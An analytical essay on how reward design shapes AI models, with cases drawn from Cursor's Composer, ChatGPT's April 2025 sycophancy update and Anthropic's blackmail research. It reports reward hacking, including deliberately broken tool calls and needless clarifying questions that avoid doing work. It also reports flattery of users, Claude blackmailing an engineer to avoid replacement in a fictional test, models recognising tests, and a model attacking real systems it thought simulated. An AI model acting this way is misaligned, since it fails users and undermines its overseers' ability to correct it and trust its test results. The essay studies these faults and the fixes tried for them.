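Composer works by making tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format to do things such as read a file or run a command. Cursor's training software originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, and Composer began to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Discarding these examples may have seemed harmless because a malformed request looks like a technical fault with no value for training.

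Suppose that a success earns +1 and a failure −1, and that the model would succeed at a task with probability p. A real attempt has an expected reward of

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

A broken call gets zero reward because the example never reaches the training program. A real attempt has an expected reward of 0.8 at p = 0.9, which is clearly better, but −0.6 at p = 0.2, which is worse. The broken call is the better choice for every task with less than an even chance of success.

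Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" this trick, but the update rule is enough to produce it. No reward directly reinforced broken calls. Each failed attempt made trying less likely and the alternatives, including broken calls, more likely, as the penalties did in the car example. When the model did produce a broken call, nothing lowered the chance of another. If a model starts with a 5% chance of a broken call on tasks with p = 0.2, that chance passes 50% after about 22 such tasks, assuming the car example's step size and that each update takes its average value.

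Cursor's fix was to include broken tool calls as negative examples. If a broken call is penalized as heavily as a failure, a real attempt is better whenever its chance of success, p, is above zero. But if a broken call scores only −0.5, the model would still do better to break the call when the expected reward of a real attempt, 2p − 1, is below −0.5. That happens on any task with less than a 25% chance of success.

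In the other failure, Composer started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it could not be penalised for code it didn't write. Tab's reward deliberately gave zero for showing nothing, because an unwanted suggestion is worse than none. But a programmer who has asked Composer for a change wants it made, so zero is much too high a reward for not making it.

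This was harder to fix because a question is sometimes the right response. The table shows three invented requests, where an edit scores +1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user rejects it. The last column shows one possible fix, in which a question scores −0.1 plus the reward for the edit that follows it.

| Request | Success if it edits at once | Success after asking | Reward for editing at once | Reward for asking, as built | Reward for asking, repaired |
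|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and easy | 90% | 90% | +0.8 | 0 | +0.7 |
| Ambiguous | 30% | 80% | −0.4 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Clear but hard | 30% | 30% | −0.4 | 0 | −0.5 |

Under the reward as built, asking scores higher than editing for both the ambiguous request and the hard one, though the user's answer helps only with the ambiguous one. The repaired reward distinguishes the two requests, but a model that asked questions until the user gave up after the third would still score −0.3, which is better than −0.4 for trying the hard edit. To prevent this, engineers would also have to count an abandoned conversation as a failure.

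In this simple model, the agent would ask questions only about requests where it had less than an even chance of success. But Cursor says a "quirk" in its real reward meant that the incentive to ask questions never reversed, and the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if nobody had intervened. Its staff saw the fall while monitoring the agent and changed the reward function to stabilise the share. Cursor has not published details of the quirk or the new formula.

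In both failures, the model escapes a penalty by not writing code. Penalizing broken tool calls does nothing about unnecessary questions, so the engineers had to find and fix each problem separately. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes more of this work on the next model. During its training, the model began to leave long stretches of reasoning in code comments, or to use only the terminal and none of its other tools. Cursor monitored for such habits and added rewards to discourage them as needed, including a penalty for creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. It also built tests of how the model handles ambiguous requests and of whether it refrains from editing when the user has only asked a question. Using both is sensible, because correcting a model for asking too many questions could easily make it ask too few.

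Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and complain when it isn't, so each hack in effect becomes a bug report. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives this some support. It describes simulated tasks in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature. The model once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and Cursor needed monitoring tools to catch such workarounds. But it was also monitoring that caught the model asking live users too many questions. And a complaint can't correct the model if the training software discards the example, as it did with the broken tool calls.

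Users also react only to what they notice. An edit with a hidden security flaw may stay in the code for years and still count as a success. Training on reactions can also reward a model for pleasing the user, as OpenAI found when it used thumbs-up data to train ChatGPT.

### Which step went wrong?

In March, users usually reacted within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expected agents to work longer without supervision, so users would respond less often but judge a finished result. Those judgements give a clearer signal of whether the work was good, but make it much harder to trace its quality to a particular step.

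Composer 2's training applied one final reward to every token the model had produced on a task. An attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and hundreds of tool calls. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets the error "Tool not found" and still completes the task, the final reward reinforces the bad call along with everything else. If the error lowers the chance of success from 70% to 69%, training still rewards the bad call in 69 cases out of 100, and it would take a very large number of attempts to detect the harm, a difficulty researchers call the credit assignment problem.

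For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor added a method it calls targeted textual feedback:

1. Find the step where the model could have done better.
2. Write a short hint, such as a reminder of which tools are available, and insert it into the text the model reads just before that step.
3. Have the model compute its probabilities for that step with the hint in place. These serve as the teacher.
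4. Adjust the weights so that the model's probabilities *without* the hint move towards the teacher's, for that step only.

Training reduces the KL divergence between two sets of probabilities, a standard measure of how far apart they are. The reward for the whole task applies as before.

Unlike a penalty alone, the hint points the model to the right choice. Suppose the model gives a missing tool a probability of 0.6, a clumsy terminal command 0.3 and the proper search tool 0.1. As in the car example, which had the same probabilities, one penalty would leave the clumsy command as likely as the missing tool. With a hint listing the available tools, the probabilities might instead be 0.01, 0.29 and 0.70. Training towards those numbers makes the missing tool less likely and the search tool more likely in the same update, even if the model had never tried the search tool at that step.

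The model is its own teacher, so the method can only work where a hint is enough to make the model behave well. Someone also has to find the faulty step and write a useful hint. Cursor applied the method to habits ranging from coding style to communication, but hasn't published how often each mistake occurred before and after. We also don't know how far each correction spreads to other steps.

According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, this feedback came from the company's team, not from users, during training in a simulated version of the editor. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) tests a way to get feedback from users. A user's next message often reveals what was wrong with the model's last answer, so the researchers compare that answer with what the model would have said had it already seen the message, and train it towards the second version. Training on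 real conversations from the WildChat collection made models better at following instructions without making them worse at other things. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) also uses no numerical rewards, on the grounds that deployed models mostly receive text, such as error messages and descriptions of what happened.

*Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback* (2026) describes a method for choosing among ways of steering a model, that is, altering its internal activity while it runs instead of retraining it. The method chooses using hints about individual steps and a delayed score for the whole task. It beat fixed steering on realistic coding benchmarks.

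### Should deployed systems keep learning?

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that deployed reinforcement learning should be continual, which supports Cursor's practice. They think that freezing a policy until its performance has dropped too far wastes information whenever the system is too limited to find the best possible policy and a reward signal is still available after release. They call this "measurable deployment". Most deployed systems still have something to learn, unlike a program that has solved checkers.

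They give four reasons why a frozen policy falls behind:

- The system's own actions change its surroundings, as when a recommender alters its users' tastes.
- The surroundings change anyway, through wear, seasons or new software libraries.
- People change what they want from the system.
- Situations come up that no finite training could have included.

Their examples include Tab and the ride company Lyft. In 2021 Lyft began matching drivers with passengers using a system that updates itself from the results. Drivers completed millions more rides a year, and annual revenue rose by more than $30 million. Lyft had first tested the system by alternating between the old and new methods in live use and comparing the outcomes.

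They also ran an experiment with a simulated pendulum whose joint slowly rusts. The learner has to swing the rod upright and hold it there. Copies frozen at various points did worse as friction grew, because they had never learned to push hard enough, while the copy that kept learning adapted. On a pendulum without rust, the frozen copies did just as well once learning had settled. The experiment shows, unsurprisingly, that continual learning helps when the world changes in ways that affect the task, but it doesn't measure how quickly a coding model becomes outdated.

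The pendulum's reward was also correct by construction, which seems to me the weakest point in applying the argument to products. Behdin and colleagues restrict their claim to cases where a reward signal "exists and can be trusted", and they admit that a failing sensor could corrupt the learning. Yet they count the rate at which users accept suggestions as reliable feedback. Composer's rewards came from similar reactions, and learning from them faster would only have made it ask the unnecessary questions sooner.

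They consider the objection that periodic retraining is already a form of continual learning. They partly agree, but they want the system itself to decide when and how to update, because human engineers may not know the right moment. Cursor's loop is quick, but people controlled the reward and had to change it twice. A fully autonomous Composer would have had no reason to make either fix, since it was scoring well on the reward it already had.

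Another objection is that engineers can test a fixed policy thoroughly before release and list its faults. Behdin and colleagues reply that a policy that was safe when tested can become unsafe as conditions change, and that retraining by hand has its own risks. They recommend monitoring continuously and keeping an older policy ready in case the new one misbehaves. This is good advice, but it doesn't solve the problem for outside auditors. Cursor could release 33 versions in a week at one every five hours, so an auditor who needed a week would report on a model that users no longer had. Some developers keep the weights frozen partly for this reason.

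Frequent small updates can also hide a slow decline. If each release made the model 0.1% worse at something, the change would be hard to detect in a test against the previous version, but after a month of releases every five hours the model would be about 13% worse. A company can guard against this by also testing each release against one fixed older version.

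## ChatGPT's flattering update of April 2025

A company that keeps an older version of its model for comparison can also restore it. OpenAI did this on 28 April 2025, four days after it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The update had made the chatbot sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*, it reassured even people who said they had harmed animals or stopped taking their medication. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the chatbot validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

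### Approval as a reward

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with several reward signals, which measure, for example, whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The weight of each signal affects what the model learns. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Users gave their approval directly through these ratings, whereas Cursor had to infer it from what programmers did with the code.

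Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI has not published the weights, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6, while 60% of ratings for the frank answer and 80% of those for the flattering one are thumbs-up. If ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer earns more when

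0.2w > 0.1(1 − w),

which means when w is above one third. At w = 0.3, the frank answer still wins by 0.67 to 0.66. Now suppose that memory lets the model personalise its praise, and thumbs-up for the flattering answer rise to 90%. Its reward becomes 0.69 and it wins. Neither change would have done this alone, since memory makes no difference to the reward when ratings have no weight. OpenAI did see memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

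OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account, published on 29 April, attributed the mistake to too much focus on short-term feedback. For example, a user told that quitting a job on impulse is brave may press thumbs-up at once and regret quitting a month later, but the rating records only the first reaction.

Repeated training can turn a small advantage in reward into a large change in behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that optimising a model against a fixed reward makes it more sycophantic if sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the highest-scoring ones. For example, if 30% of a model's answers flatter the user but 60% of its best-scoring answers do, training that favours the best-scoring answers will raise the share of flattering answers above 30%.

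### Why the tests didn't stop it

OpenAI tested the update offline by running it on prepared questions, and the results generally looked good, including those for behaviour. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But none of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk of it in GPT-4o for some time.

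The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model to get better ratings. A good result was therefore likely whether the answers had improved or only become more flattering. This is the usual problem with reward hacking, and a larger test would not have helped unless it measured something else.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who try out each model by talking to it, reported that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some were concerned about the change in tone and style, but none named sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite these concerns because users in the A/B test had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The decision was understandable, because a vague complaint about tone is hard to weigh against data from users. But the testers were the only people in the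 process whose judgement did not depend on how much users enjoyed the answers.

### New instructions, then the old model

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and responded in two ways.

Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before every conversation. This is quick because it requires no training. OpenAI expected the change to remove much of the harm but published no measurements. The weights stayed the same, so the new instructions had to counteract whatever tendency to flatter the model had learned. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) cites the former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin, who argued that prompting alone could not easily undo flattery trained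 into the weights. OpenAI later wrote in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that system prompts are easy to modify but affect a model's output less than further training does.

On Monday OpenAI started a full rollback, replacing the new weights with those of the previous version. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems. The Decoder reported that free users had the old version back by Tuesday and that paying users would get it later that day.

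A rollback is more reliable than most corrections because people already know how the old version behaves. ChatGPT's users had been talking to the old version until the previous week, so OpenAI did not have to predict the results of more training. A rollback also works when nobody knows exactly what went wrong. If the update caused the flattery, removing the update removes the flattery from every conversation, including kinds that nobody thought to test. Fine-tuning the model on examples of good behaviour might have stopped it from praising people who gave up their medication but left it just as flattering about people's business plans.

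But rolling back the model did not train it to avoid flattery, because the old weights contained no trace of the mistake. If OpenAI had repeated the same training, it would presumably have got the same flattery again. To prevent that, the company had to change how it trained and tested its models. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to its testers' impressions and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

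The rollback also discarded any improvements the update had made, such as those from fresher data. Waymo would have faced a similar trade-off if it had responded to its school bus problem by withdrawing the August release, which had changed how the cars predicted traffic. Rolling back makes most sense when the fault is serious, the update is recent and the gains are small enough to do without for a while.

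### Flattery that was there before

GPT-4o was somewhat sycophantic even without the April update, so rolling the update back could not remove the fault entirely. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of such flattery in three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. The first stage teaches a model to predict text, the second fine-tunes it on example answers, and a later one trains it on people's preferences between answers.

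Most of the sycophancy was present before the models learned from preferences. On a test of how readily models protect a user's self-image, SmolLM3 scored 41.2% after the first stage, 76.6% after fine-tuning on examples and 74.5% at the end. Across three models and three tests, preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. These results are consistent with the proof in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that a reward amplifies flattery under a certain condition, which may not have held in the other five cases. The thumbs-up signal could still have made GPT-4o more sycophantic, since GPT-4o is a different model with a different mixture of rewards. But the results suggest that removing one bad reward would still leave a good deal of flattery.

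### From GPT-4o to GPT-5

OpenAI went further with GPT-5, released in August 2025. During training, a grader scored the model's answers for sycophancy in conversations like those of real users, and OpenAI used the score as a reward signal. The table shows the results on a fixed set of messages chosen because they might draw a bad response, with lower scores being better.

| Model | Sycophancy score |
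|---|---|
| GPT-4o, the latest version at the time | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, fast version | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 0.040 |

In early tests with live traffic, the fast version gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users. The GPT-4o in this comparison was the one OpenAI offered more than three months after the rollback, so the rollback had left plenty of room to reduce sycophancy further.

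OpenAI both trained the model and reported these figures, and it does not say how much the grader used for testing differed from the one used for training. If the two were similar, GPT-5 could have learned to give answers that the grader scored well, just as the April update gave answers that users liked. The lower rate in live traffic makes this less likely only if OpenAI measured that rate without a similar grader.

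An outside test found a real but smaller reduction in flattery itself. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, had another model play a user with delusional, conspiratorial or pseudo-scientific ideas. Research assistants copied its messages into ChatGPT for 20 turns at a time and graded every reply. In 14 such conversations with each model, GPT-4o showed about three times as much bad behaviour (flattery, escalation, harmful advice and support for delusions) as GPT-5. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, quote the average scores for overt praise alone as 1.66 for GPT-4o and 0.78 for GPT-5, a fall of about half. Kirgis and colleagues concluded that GPT-5 was still sycophantic and rarely pushed back against the user. They also tested one of OpenAI's models twice through its API, the connection that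 software developers use, and found that its behaviour had completely reversed within two months, so a result for a named model may stop being true without any announcement.

Some commercial pressure also favored flattery. Soon after GPT-5 appeared, OpenAI gave it a warmer manner, with remarks such as "Good question". Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* quotes the company's statement that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, but objects that OpenAI didn't explain how praising a user's question differs from sycophancy. OpenAI had also intended to retire GPT-4o in August 2025 but kept it available until 13 February 2026. Silberling's (2026) *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* reports that GPT-4o still had the highest sycophancy score of any OpenAI model when the company withdrew it.

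### Flattery in 2026

Klem and Peters tested later models from four companies on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In 1,000 of the posts, the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, and a grading model checked whether each reply validated the poster, softened its criticism or accepted the poster's framing. The researchers also presented 1,000 other quarrels from both sides, and counted a model as sycophantic if it told each party they had done nothing wrong. They used the ordinary chat websites and the API. The table combines all four measures.

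| Model | Chat website | API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |

Most of the posts behind ChatGPT's 81.6% were chosen because the author deserved criticism, so the figure does not show how often its everyday answers are flattering. Softening criticism can also be ordinary politeness. Telling both sides of the same quarrel that they are right is harder to defend. On that measure, ChatGPT was 24.2 percentage points worse on its website than through the API, while DeepSeek was much better on its website, at 43.0% against 82.3% through the API.

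The gap may exist because the chat websites add instructions and features that the API lacks, but the study could not identify the cause. The gap matters when checking whether a correction worked, because most sycophancy research uses the API. A developer could reduce flattery in the model and then bring some of it back by instructing the model to be warm.

None of these studies included the version that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. Their scores can't be compared directly because the studies measured different things. Together, they make it likely that GPT-5 flattered users less than GPT-4o did, and they show that flattery was still common in a later ChatGPT model.

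OpenAI has continued to work on sycophancy. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), published in August, describes a model tuned to offer "a helpful correction when simply agreeing wouldn't be useful", but gives no figure for how often it does so. The accompanying system card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), has no section on sycophancy. Its closest measure is emotional reliance, tested in long conversations with simulated users who try to provoke bad replies. In these tests, 96.1% of replies were acceptable, compared with 98.9% for the previous model, a difference OpenAI did not count as statistically significant. The company may well run the sycophancy tests it promised in 2025, but without published results, outsiders can't use them to check whether the correction has lasted.

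### The goblins

A reward can also change behaviour in settings where the developers never applied it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a mostly harmless example. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often, usually in metaphors.

OpenAI traced the habit to "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could choose. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Engineers compared answers to the same training tasks and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

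Training applied this reward only when the model was instructed to be nerdy. But as the creatures became more common in those answers, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the instructions. The same weights produce both kinds of answer, so the update spread from one to the other, as the penalty did between stopping places in the toy car. OpenAI also used some of the model's own answers as examples for later fine-tuning, which could strengthen the habit.

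In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. However, it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and the new model mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 although it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress these mentions. A rollback would have been a poor remedy because the habit had built up over several releases, and returning to a model from before GPT-5.1 would have discarded months of other improvements.

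## Claude and blackmail: which corrections carried over to new situations

The goblins spread by accident from one ChatGPT personality to the others. When developers correct a fault, they usually hope the correction will spread too, because they can't train a model on every situation in which the fault might appear. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied this after finding in 2025 that Claude sometimes resorted to blackmail in a fictional office. Its researchers trained copies of one model on different sets of examples, then compared how the copies behaved in the original test and in situations unlike it.

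### The affair in the inbox

In the best-known scenario, Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company and could read the company's emails. The emails implied that the company would soon replace Claude with another AI system, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Claude's instructions were to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing Claude's values.

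Researchers call this agentic misalignment, meaning that a model working as an agent takes harmful action on its own initiative, for example to avoid replacement or reach a goal. Models from other companies, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did it too. Fortune (2025) reported that the company and its staff were fictional. Later in 2025, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's safety report, that it had never seen Claude do anything comparable in the real world. The fault was found in a test, so the 84% does not indicate how often Claude would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

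In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute Claude's blackmail mostly to training that failed to discourage it, rather than to training that accidentally encouraged it. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chats in which the model had no tools, so it had little practice in behaving well as an agent with an email account. They think the model fell back on what it had learned from internet text, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs, and treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story. This explanation fits well with an experiment that used a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, in which Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

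### Ten thousand examples of resisting temptation

The obvious correction was to train the model on examples of how to behave in such situations. Kutasov and colleagues generated scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way of achieving it, such as sabotaging a competing system that might replace it. They had the model respond, kept about 10,000 responses in which it didn't take the unethical option, and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on them. They then tested whether it would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

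Training Sonnet 4 on 10,000 examples of the right choice in very similar situations reduced its rate of misbehaviour in these tests only from 22% to 15%. Choosing the examples with the model that scored answers in Claude's ordinary training worked even less well, probably because that model was no better than Claude at identifying good behaviour in these settings.

The researchers then produced a second set of examples by giving the model extra instructions while it wrote its responses, and deleted those instructions before training. The most effective instructions told the model to acknowledge uncertainty, oppose deception, object openly to rules it found unjust and leave the final decision to humans. The researchers again kept only responses in which it resisted the temptation. The model therefore took the same actions in both sets, but explained them more fully in the second.

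In one example from the first set, an AI that assesses damaged ships considers sabotaging a rival system. It spends most of its answer on its goals and the rival's failures, then declines because sabotage would compromise its integrity. In an example from the second set, an AI that could alter performance data notes that this would falsify records. It also thinks the comparison with its rival is unfair and plans to say so through the proper channels. The table shows how training on each kind of example affected Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour.

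| Training examples | Amount of text, in tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with fuller ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples of that kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

### Advice about other people's dilemmas

In the last set, a user asks for advice about a problem and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around someone's oversight. The temptation is the user's, not the model's. Kutasov and colleagues call this the "difficult advice" dataset. It worked as well as the largest set of lookalike scenarios while using about one twenty-eighth as much text.

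In one randomly chosen example, a security architect for a power grid is struggling with fast automated attacks. Staff must approve any defensive measure that could affect more than 10% of the network, a rule introduced after an automated response cut off 47,000 customers. The architect wants to raise the limit to 20% or 25% and asks Claude for a number. Claude declines to pick one, since the people responsible for the grid should decide. It suggests finding out why the earlier response went wrong, letting software take small, reversible steps on its own, and speeding up approvals.

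This has little in common with blackmailing an engineer over an affair. In the toy car, a correction spread only to places that shared features with the mistake. If something similar happens here, the network's features for the two situations must overlap more than the stories do, perhaps because both involve someone who could reach a goal by getting around the people in charge. Nobody has shown that this explanation is right, but it would account for why examples so different from the test could work so well.

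The model trained on advice also reasoned differently in the blackmail scenario. Untrained models often described blackmail as a grey area and went ahead, citing the importance of their goal. In the sample that Kutasov and colleagues published, the trained model listed five options, including blackmail and telling the company's leaders about the affair. It rejected those two as misuses of private information, then accepted the shutdown because the company had decided on it through a legitimate process.

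However, the researchers chose the dilemmas with a known fault in mind, the tested model's willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. They gave a summary of this fault to the model that wrote the dilemmas and asked it for relevant principles. The advice therefore involved a principle close to the one in the test, even though it took a very different form. A correction can carry over to distant cases, but here people had already worked out which principle the model was missing.

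### Reasons, or just better answers?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right can work better than showing it the action. The best evidence is the fall from 15% to 3%, because both sets showed the model resisting temptation. But the extra instructions also promoted particular values, such as leaving decisions to humans, so the second set contained different reasons as well as more of them.

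Another experiment complicates the explanation. To produce the advice, a model drafted a problem, revised it, and wrote an answer under an instruction to follow Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave. Another copy of the model then reread the answer beside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it. When the researchers skipped the revision of the problems, misbehaviour in the tests rose only from 1% to 2%, but when they skipped the final rewriting, it rose to 19%, barely better than with no training.

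The dilemmas were the same kind in both cases, so neither their subject nor how much they differed from the test was enough on its own. The unrewritten answers presumably gave reasons too, since the model wrote them under an instruction to follow the constitution. It seems the reasons had to be good, or at least consistent with each other. Data quality therefore explains much of the result, and it would be misleading to credit giving reasons alone.

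Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, more directly compared giving reasons with adding other kinds of detail. They wrote three versions of the same five rules for a model: the bare rules, the rules with many subrules, and the rules with explanations of the values behind them. The two longer versions were the same length. For each version, they trained open models on documents discussing it and then on examples of good behaviour. Adding either subrules or explanations reduced agentic misalignment. The explanations did more to stop a model from twisting its own rules to justify harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this at a rate of 20% with the bare rules, 12% with the subrules and 2% with the explanations.

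The gap in training on tools could be another explanation. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of tools and more varied instructions to ordinary safety training, in which users make harmful requests. The model never needed the tools, but its behaviour in the agentic tests improved somewhat faster, apparently because the original training had been too uniform. But the advice set contained only chats and still reduced misbehaviour to about 1%, so the model did not need examples of good behaviour with tools to behave well with them.

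### A better score on a less useful test

Training the model on temptations resembling those in the test improved its test score but did little to improve its behaviour elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit, in which one AI puts the model through many simulated situations and another grades its behaviour. The lookalike examples did not reduce misbehaviour on the audit's held-out measures. The model trained on advice did better on the audit's overall measure of misbehaviour than models trained on either the smaller or the larger lookalike set.

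This also makes the remaining fault harder to find. Suppose there are 100 kinds of situation in which a model might harm someone to reach its goal, and the test covers three of them. If developers haven't trained the model on those three, a clean result is a fairly good sign about the other 97. But if they have trained it on thousands of copies of the three, it may get a clean result even when most of the problem remains, so they can no longer rely on the test to detect it.

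Anthropic's released models show something similar. It trained only Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 on the lookalike scenarios. According to the system card, Sonnet 4.5 took a deceptive action in response to two of about 52,000 prompts from Anthropic's agentic misalignment tests. But Kutasov and colleagues report that in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, for which Anthropic used the newer methods.

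The comparison is not a controlled experiment, because Opus 4.5 is a larger and later model and Anthropic had also changed other parts of its training. Anthropic doesn't give the two rates either. Outside the blackmail test, Sonnet 4.5 did better than earlier Claude models on every measure of harmful independent action in that year's audit, so its training as a whole carried over to some extent. The experiments on copies of Sonnet 4 are better evidence about the lookalike examples, because the researchers varied only the training examples.

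Anthropic trained the models, wrote most of the tests and used its own models to grade many of the answers, so outside results matter. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Sonnet 4.5 in its own scenarios about being replaced. The model acted to preserve itself 1.9 times less often than Sonnet 4 and 3.3 times less often than Opus 4.1. This improvement is much smaller than the one in Anthropic's own tests, where misbehaviour nearly disappeared. We would expect such a difference if the correction weakened as situations became less like the training examples, but the institute's findings were preliminary and it counted a broader range of actions.

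Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the May 2026 research, reports that Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have never resorted to blackmail in this evaluation, whereas Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. This is now fairly weak evidence about how the newer models would behave elsewhere, because the scenario has been public since 2025 and they may have been trained on descriptions of it. Kutasov and colleagues used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 partly because Anthropic had finished the first stage of training both models before the scenario became public.

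### Recognising a test

A model might also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Sonnet 4.5's outputs mentioned testing in 16.6% of the UK institute's scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, saw no strategic deception from Sonnet 4.5 but could not rule out that this was partly because the model recognised the tests. Anthropic decided not to publish full blackmail results for Haiku 4.5. Simon Willison quotes its explanation that the suite contained many similar variants of three core scenarios, and that Haiku's outputs often stated that it was being evaluated. For the same reason, the 52,000 prompts are weaker evidence than their number suggests.

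A model may recognise a test without saying so, so excluding the runs in which it mentions one may not exclude every run in which it recognised one. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) looks for this unspoken recognition by finding, for each word, a pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to use that word later. The patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active while Sonnet 4.5 was reading the blackmail emails, before it had written anything. When the researchers switched off these and related patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, put the rate at about 7%, up from zero.

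Recognising the test therefore accounts for some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour, but probably not most of it. In similar experiments that Anthropic ran before the model's release, Sonnet 4.5 never behaved worse overall than Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1, and it usually behaved better. The 7% figure could be too low, because switching off a few patterns may not remove all of the model's suspicion that it is being tested. It could also be too high if the intervention disturbed something else in the model.

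Training on similar temptations might make this problem worse, since a model that sees thousands of staged dilemmas could learn to recognise them. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising artificial scenarios grew stronger during training. A model can also mistake a real situation for a staged one. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) cites an incident in which a Claude model kept attacking real computer systems on the grounds that they were simulated. Its good behaviour in tests it recognised would not have revealed this danger.

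OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), written with Apollo Research, had reported a similar success. Teaching the model o3 to reason from written principles against deception reduced its covert actions from 13% to 0.4% in scenarios that other researchers built separately. But deception in realistic chats fell less, from 31.4% to 14.2%, and the trained models recognised tests more often.

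### Teaching the constitution

Kutasov and colleagues also tried a correction with no examples of the model answering anyone. They took a model trained only to predict text and trained it further on documents that other models had written about Claude's constitution, in the style of blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. They added fictional stories about AIs that behave well. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and none was specifically about blackmail. Narration let the writers describe the character's thinking, including how it handled criticism or set boundaries.

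They then gave the model a little general chat training so it could hold a conversation. Adding a large set of the documents and stories reduced this model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These figures are not comparable with the 22% and 1% in the table, because the starting model had much less safety training and this test covered only blackmail. Training on the documents also required far more text than training on the advice. In one series of experiments, the rate was still falling at 350 million tokens.

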